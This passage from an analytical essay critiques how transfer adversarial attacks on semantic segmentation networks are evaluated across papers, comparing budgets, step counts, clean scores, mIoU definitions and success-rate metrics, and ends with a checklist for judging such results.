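| Jia and colleagues | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | random noise |
| *FSPGD* | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | random noise |
| Song and colleagues | 8/255 | not stated | 10 | clean image |

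A budget of 0.03 is 7.65/255, so the budgets are practically equal. The step counts differ by a factor of up to 100, but some steps take more computation than others. SegTrans, the attack by Song and colleagues, uses five masked images in each of its ten steps, for a total of 50 gradient computations. Dynamic scaling needs 1,000, which is 20 times as many.

### Where 18 points could come from

Jia and colleagues and *FSPGD* tested four of the same attacks on the same pair of architectures, from PSPNet-Res50 to PSPNet-Res101 on VOC:

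| Attack | Jia and colleagues | *FSPGD* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 79.11 | 78.39 | −0.7 |
| PGD | 36.91 | 54.73 | 17.8 |
| SegPGD | 36.76 | 54.10 | 17.3 |
| NI (momentum) | 30.18 | 33.49 | 3.3 |
| TI (blurred gradients) | 35.43 | 64.50 | 29.1 |

Momentum did almost as well in *FSPGD* as it did for Jia and colleagues, so the networks in *FSPGD* are probably not simply harder to attack. Whatever differs between the two studies affects PGD far more than momentum. Perturbation strength may explain this, since momentum uses more of the budget than PGD does. Overfitting may also play a part, because DI, the random-resizing attack, left only 32.00 in *FSPGD*, although its perturbations were no stronger than PGD's when He and colleagues measured them. For TI, the most likely cause is a wider blurring kernel.

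The two papers document only some of the possible causes:

| Possible cause | Documented? |
|---|---|
| Budget, step size, number of steps | Yes, identical |
| Shared backbone | Yes, different ResNet depths in both |
| Training images | Partly: 10,582 in *FSPGD*, while Jia and colleagues list VOC's own 1,464 and mention no others |
| Starting weights and training schedule | No |
| Crop size and resizing | No |
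| Starting point of the PGD baseline | No |

Resizing deserves suspicion because it can have a very large effect. In the test by Gu and colleagues, shrinking the attacked image to 75% raised PSPNet-Res50's score from 2.17 to 56.11. Resizing between the attack and the test can't fully explain the results in *FSPGD*, because PGD lowered the source model's score to 7.72 there. But both networks may have received smaller images or different crops than Jia and colleagues used, and neither paper gives those sizes.

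An evaluator can raise a model's score under attack by running the network at several image sizes and combining the predictions, even without resizing the attacked image beforehand. This is a common way to improve clean scores. In the same test by Gu and colleagues, it raised PSPNet-Res50's score from 2.17 to 6.52.

The baseline also affects how large a new attack's advantage looks. On this pair, FSPGD removes 32 points more than PGD but only 11 more than momentum and 10 more than DI. The last two margins are better measures of the method because they depend less on whatever made PGD so weak in that study.

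### The same name, a different network

"PSPNet-Res50" names an architecture, so two groups can use the name for networks with very different weights. Its clean score on Cityscapes is 60.58 for Song and colleagues, about 65 for Gu and colleagues and in *FSPGD*, 74.20 for Jia and colleagues, and about 78 for Cai and colleagues and in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, which introduced BMAT. The BMAT experiments used models from MMSegmentation, a public toolbox, so other researchers can at least obtain networks from the same collection.

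Dividing by the clean score doesn't remove these differences. Here is plain PGD on Cityscapes from DeepLabv3-Res50 to PSPNet-Res101:

| Study | Clean | Under attack | Relative mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 63.01 | 21.72 | 34% |
| *FSPGD* | 65.65 | 25.11 | 38% |
| BMAT paper | 78.34 | 11.43 | 15% |

Relative mIoU can't make results from different networks and settings comparable. The network with the best clean score kept the smallest share of it, but this doesn't mean that better networks are easier to attack. Gu and colleagues took five attack steps, while the BMAT paper's main text gives no attack budget for segmentation, so the attacks may not be comparable.

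Training can matter even more than it does in this table. Gu and colleagues used perturbations from an FCN on VGG-16 to attack two versions of PSPNet-Res50 on VOC. The ordinary version fell from 78.55 to 29.79 under the fixed-scale attack and to 12.21 under dynamic scaling. The version trained on attacked images started at 73.46 and fell only to 67.66 and 66.89, respectively. The advantage of dynamic scaling was therefore 17.6 points on the first version and 0.8 on the second, although both have the same architecture.

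Averages also depend on which model pairs are included. When PSPNet-Res50 is the source for PGD, the three other networks in the VOC matrix by Jia and colleagues score 26.9 on average. Without DeepLabv3-Res50, which has the same backbone as the source, the average is 37.8. *FSPGD* leaves out all pairs with a common encoder, which raises its averages.

### How much do repeated results vary?

Few of these papers give error bars. Song and colleagues repeated SegTrans with different random seeds and reported a small standard error. *FSPGD* reports three different scores, in separate tables, for the same attack from PSPNet-Res101 to PSPNet-Res50 with the chosen threshold and layer: 12.57, 12.76 and 12.48. If these come from separate runs, the random start changes the score by about 0.3 points.

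Other sources of error are larger than the variation between seeds. Two versions of the FSPGD paper give different Cityscapes scores for PSPNet-Res101 under PGD from PSPNet-Res50, 21.43 in one and 18.80 in the other, although the clean score is 65.65 in both. Another PGD result, from DeepLabv3-Res101 to PSPNet-Res50 on VOC, is 56.36 in the main text and 59.36 in the supplement, where someone probably mistyped a digit. Repeating an attack with new seeds would not reveal either problem, so error bars from seeds cover only a small part of the uncertainty. A one-point lead over another group's published score is therefore not evidence of a better attack.

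Readers also need to check that baseline attacks work on their own source models. Dense Adversary Generation, the 2017 attack, almost completely destroyed its source model's predictions in the original experiments. In *FSPGD*, the same attack lowered the score of its source, PSPNet-Res50, from 80.22 to 65.82, a drop of 18%. It lowered PSPNet-Res101's score by 20% and that of an FCN on VGG-16 by 35%. An attack that harms its source less than other networks behaves more like random noise than a working attack. Dense Adversary Generation changes the image very little at each step, so running fewer steps than the original experiments allowed might explain the failure.

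EBAD, the ensemble attack by Cai and colleagues, is another baseline whose measured strength varies between papers, which may run it with different settings. Song and colleagues found it the strongest of the older attacks on average. In the BMAT experiments, which gave it one extra network, it was slightly weaker than PGD when transferred from an FCN to PSPNet-Res101, leaving the target with 7.05 points compared with 6.83 for PGD.

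Designers also tend to tune their attacks on the same targets they later report. *FSPGD* tuned both the layer it attacks and the threshold for counting two features as similar this way. PSPNet-Res101 keeps 22.24 points with the chosen threshold of 0.5 and 43.03 with a threshold of 0. The second result is still better for the attacker than PGD's 54.73 but worse than momentum's 33.49, so the attack would have lost its lead with a poorly guessed threshold.

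### One comparison across papers

Dynamic scaling and TranSegPGD come from different papers, but their results on VOC can be compared to a limited extent. The two groups very probably used the same trained networks, since the clean scores match and Jindong Gu is an author of both papers. The plain attacks in the two papers also leave almost equal scores on this pair, 37.06 and 36.91.

| Attack, PSPNet-Res50 to PSPNet-Res101 | Steps | mIoU | Relative mIoU |
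|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic scaling | 1,000 | 16.10 | 20% |
| TranSegPGD | 20 | 34.57 | 44% |
| TranSegPGD with momentum | 20 | 26.42 | 33% |

Dynamic scaling does far better despite a slightly smaller budget. But it also takes 50 times as many steps, so the table can't show whether resizing works better than sorting pixels by divergence. Giving TranSegPGD more steps might not help, because attacks at a fixed scale overfit quickly on ResNet sources. Dynamic scaling would probably do worse with fewer steps, because a 20-step attack tries only 20 image sizes.

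Song and colleagues come closer to a fair test by running TranSegPGD with the same attack parameters as an attack they call D-Scaling, for which they cite Gu and colleagues. Excluding three D-Scaling results that are probably copying errors, D-Scaling removed more points than TranSegPGD in all nine settings, by 1.8 to 9.9 points and by 6 on average. So resizing seems to be the better method even with few steps, but by much less than the 18 points in the table above.

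The comparison doesn't extend to Cityscapes, because the two groups evidently used different networks there. Gu and colleagues report a clean score of 63.01 for PSPNet-Res101, while Jia and colleagues report 76.04.

A fair test would run both attacks on the same networks and images, with the same budget and starting point, and plot the target's score at 20, 200 and 1,000 gradient computations. A single count isn't enough because the ranking can change along the way. The BMAT paper illustrates this with classifiers. It tests RAP, which looks for perturbations whose effect survives small changes. With 40 backward passes (one per gradient computation), RAP fooled 5.44% of images on average and PGD fooled 8.00%. With 400 passes RAP reached 9.68%, so which attack looks better depends on which RAP result a reader sees.

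Both sides should also choose their settings on networks that aren't among the reported targets, and both should run with and without momentum.

### Points, percentages and "success"

Song and colleagues write their attack success rate as a percentage, although it is the number of mIoU points lost and can't exceed the target's clean score. Two results from their VOC matrix show the problem:

| Source → target | Clean | Under attack | "Success rate" | Relative mIoU |
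|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv1-MobileNet → FCN-MobileNet | 52.98 | 1.14 | 51.84 | 2% |
| DeepLabv3+-Res50 → DeepLabv3+-MobileNet | 70.61 | 18.80 | 51.81 | 27% |

The success rates are nearly equal, but the first attack destroyed the label maps, while the second left more than a quarter of the clean score intact. No attack on the FCN could have a success rate above 52.98.

In their remote sensing study, Yu and colleagues divided the drop by the clean score, so their success rate runs from 0 to 100% as long as the attack lowers the score. If a network's mIoU fell from 60 to 15, the success rate would be 45 when defined as the drop itself and 75% when the drop is divided by the clean score, and the relative mIoU would be 25%. Readers can calculate all three if a paper reports both the clean score and the score under attack.

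Claims of improvement have the same ambiguity. Song and colleagues report an "8.55%" lead over EBAD, which is 8.55 points on an average of 43.0, or a relative gain of about a fifth.

Papers may even calculate mIoU differently. Shelhamer and colleagues pool the pixel counts over the dataset before they calculate each class's IoU, while Song and colleagues describe calculating within each sample and then averaging. Suppose a network correctly labels a cat of 10,000 pixels in one photograph and completely misses a cat of 100 pixels in another, with no other errors involving cats. The pooled IoU for cats is 10,000/10,100, or 99%, while the average over the two images is 50%. A paper's code may well use the pooled version whatever its text says, but the difference is large enough to be worth checking.

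### The score of a useless label map

An attack can make a label map worthless without bringing the mIoU to zero. If a network with $C$ classes gives every pixel the same label, and that class covers a share $s$ of the true pixels, its IoU is $s$ and every other IoU is zero. The score is therefore

$$\mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{s}{C}$$

Background covers about three-quarters of the pixels in VOC, so this gives an all-background map the 3.6 points mentioned at the start. The exact share hardly matters, since 73% would give 3.5. On a network with a clean score of 79, either score is a relative mIoU of 4% to 5%.

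This is the lowest score an attack can reach by erasing every object, but other attacks can go lower. If all the pixels became "sheep" and sheep covered 1% of the dataset, the score would be 0.05. In the experiments by Jia and colleagues, PGD lowers the score of its source model, PSPNet-Res50, to 4.60, and TranSegPGD lowers it to 1.55. Multiplying 1.55 by the 21 classes gives 32.6, so the background's IoU can't be above 32.6% even if every other class is at zero. TranSegPGD must therefore have broken up the background as well as the objects. For someone who needs to find a person or a car in the picture, though, both maps are probably useless.

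Cityscapes has no catch-all background class, but the formula still applies. If road covered 40% of the pixels, labelling every pixel as road would give a mean IoU of about 2.1% over the 19 classes.

Low scores also distort percentages. In the BMAT experiments, with DeepLabv3-Res50 as the source, the momentum attack lowers PSPNet-Res50's score to 3.77 points and BMAT lowers it to 1.86. That is a 51% reduction, but the momentum attack had already removed 95% of the clean score. On SETR, a transformer, switching from momentum to BMAT lowers the score from 43.38 to 42.61, or by 2%. Averaging such percentages gives the most weight to the targets with the fewest points left to lose. A smaller perturbation budget, at which the targets keep a fair part of their clean scores, would separate the attacks better.

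### A checklist for transfer results

- Which trained networks did the researchers use, and what is each one's clean score? A public checkpoint is best.
- Do the source and target share a backbone, or the weights from which training started? Averages should keep such pairs separate.
- What image size did the networks receive, and did anything resize the image between the attack and the test?
- How many gradient computations did each attack use, and how does the target's score change as that number grows?
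- What was the budget, and how strong were the perturbations in practice?
- Does every baseline work on its own source model, and do the baselines include momentum?
- Did the researchers choose the attack's settings on networks other than the reported targets?
- Does "success" mean points lost, the share of the clean score lost, or something else?
- Is the lead larger than the variation between repeated runs, and are the scores clearly above that of a label map with a single class?
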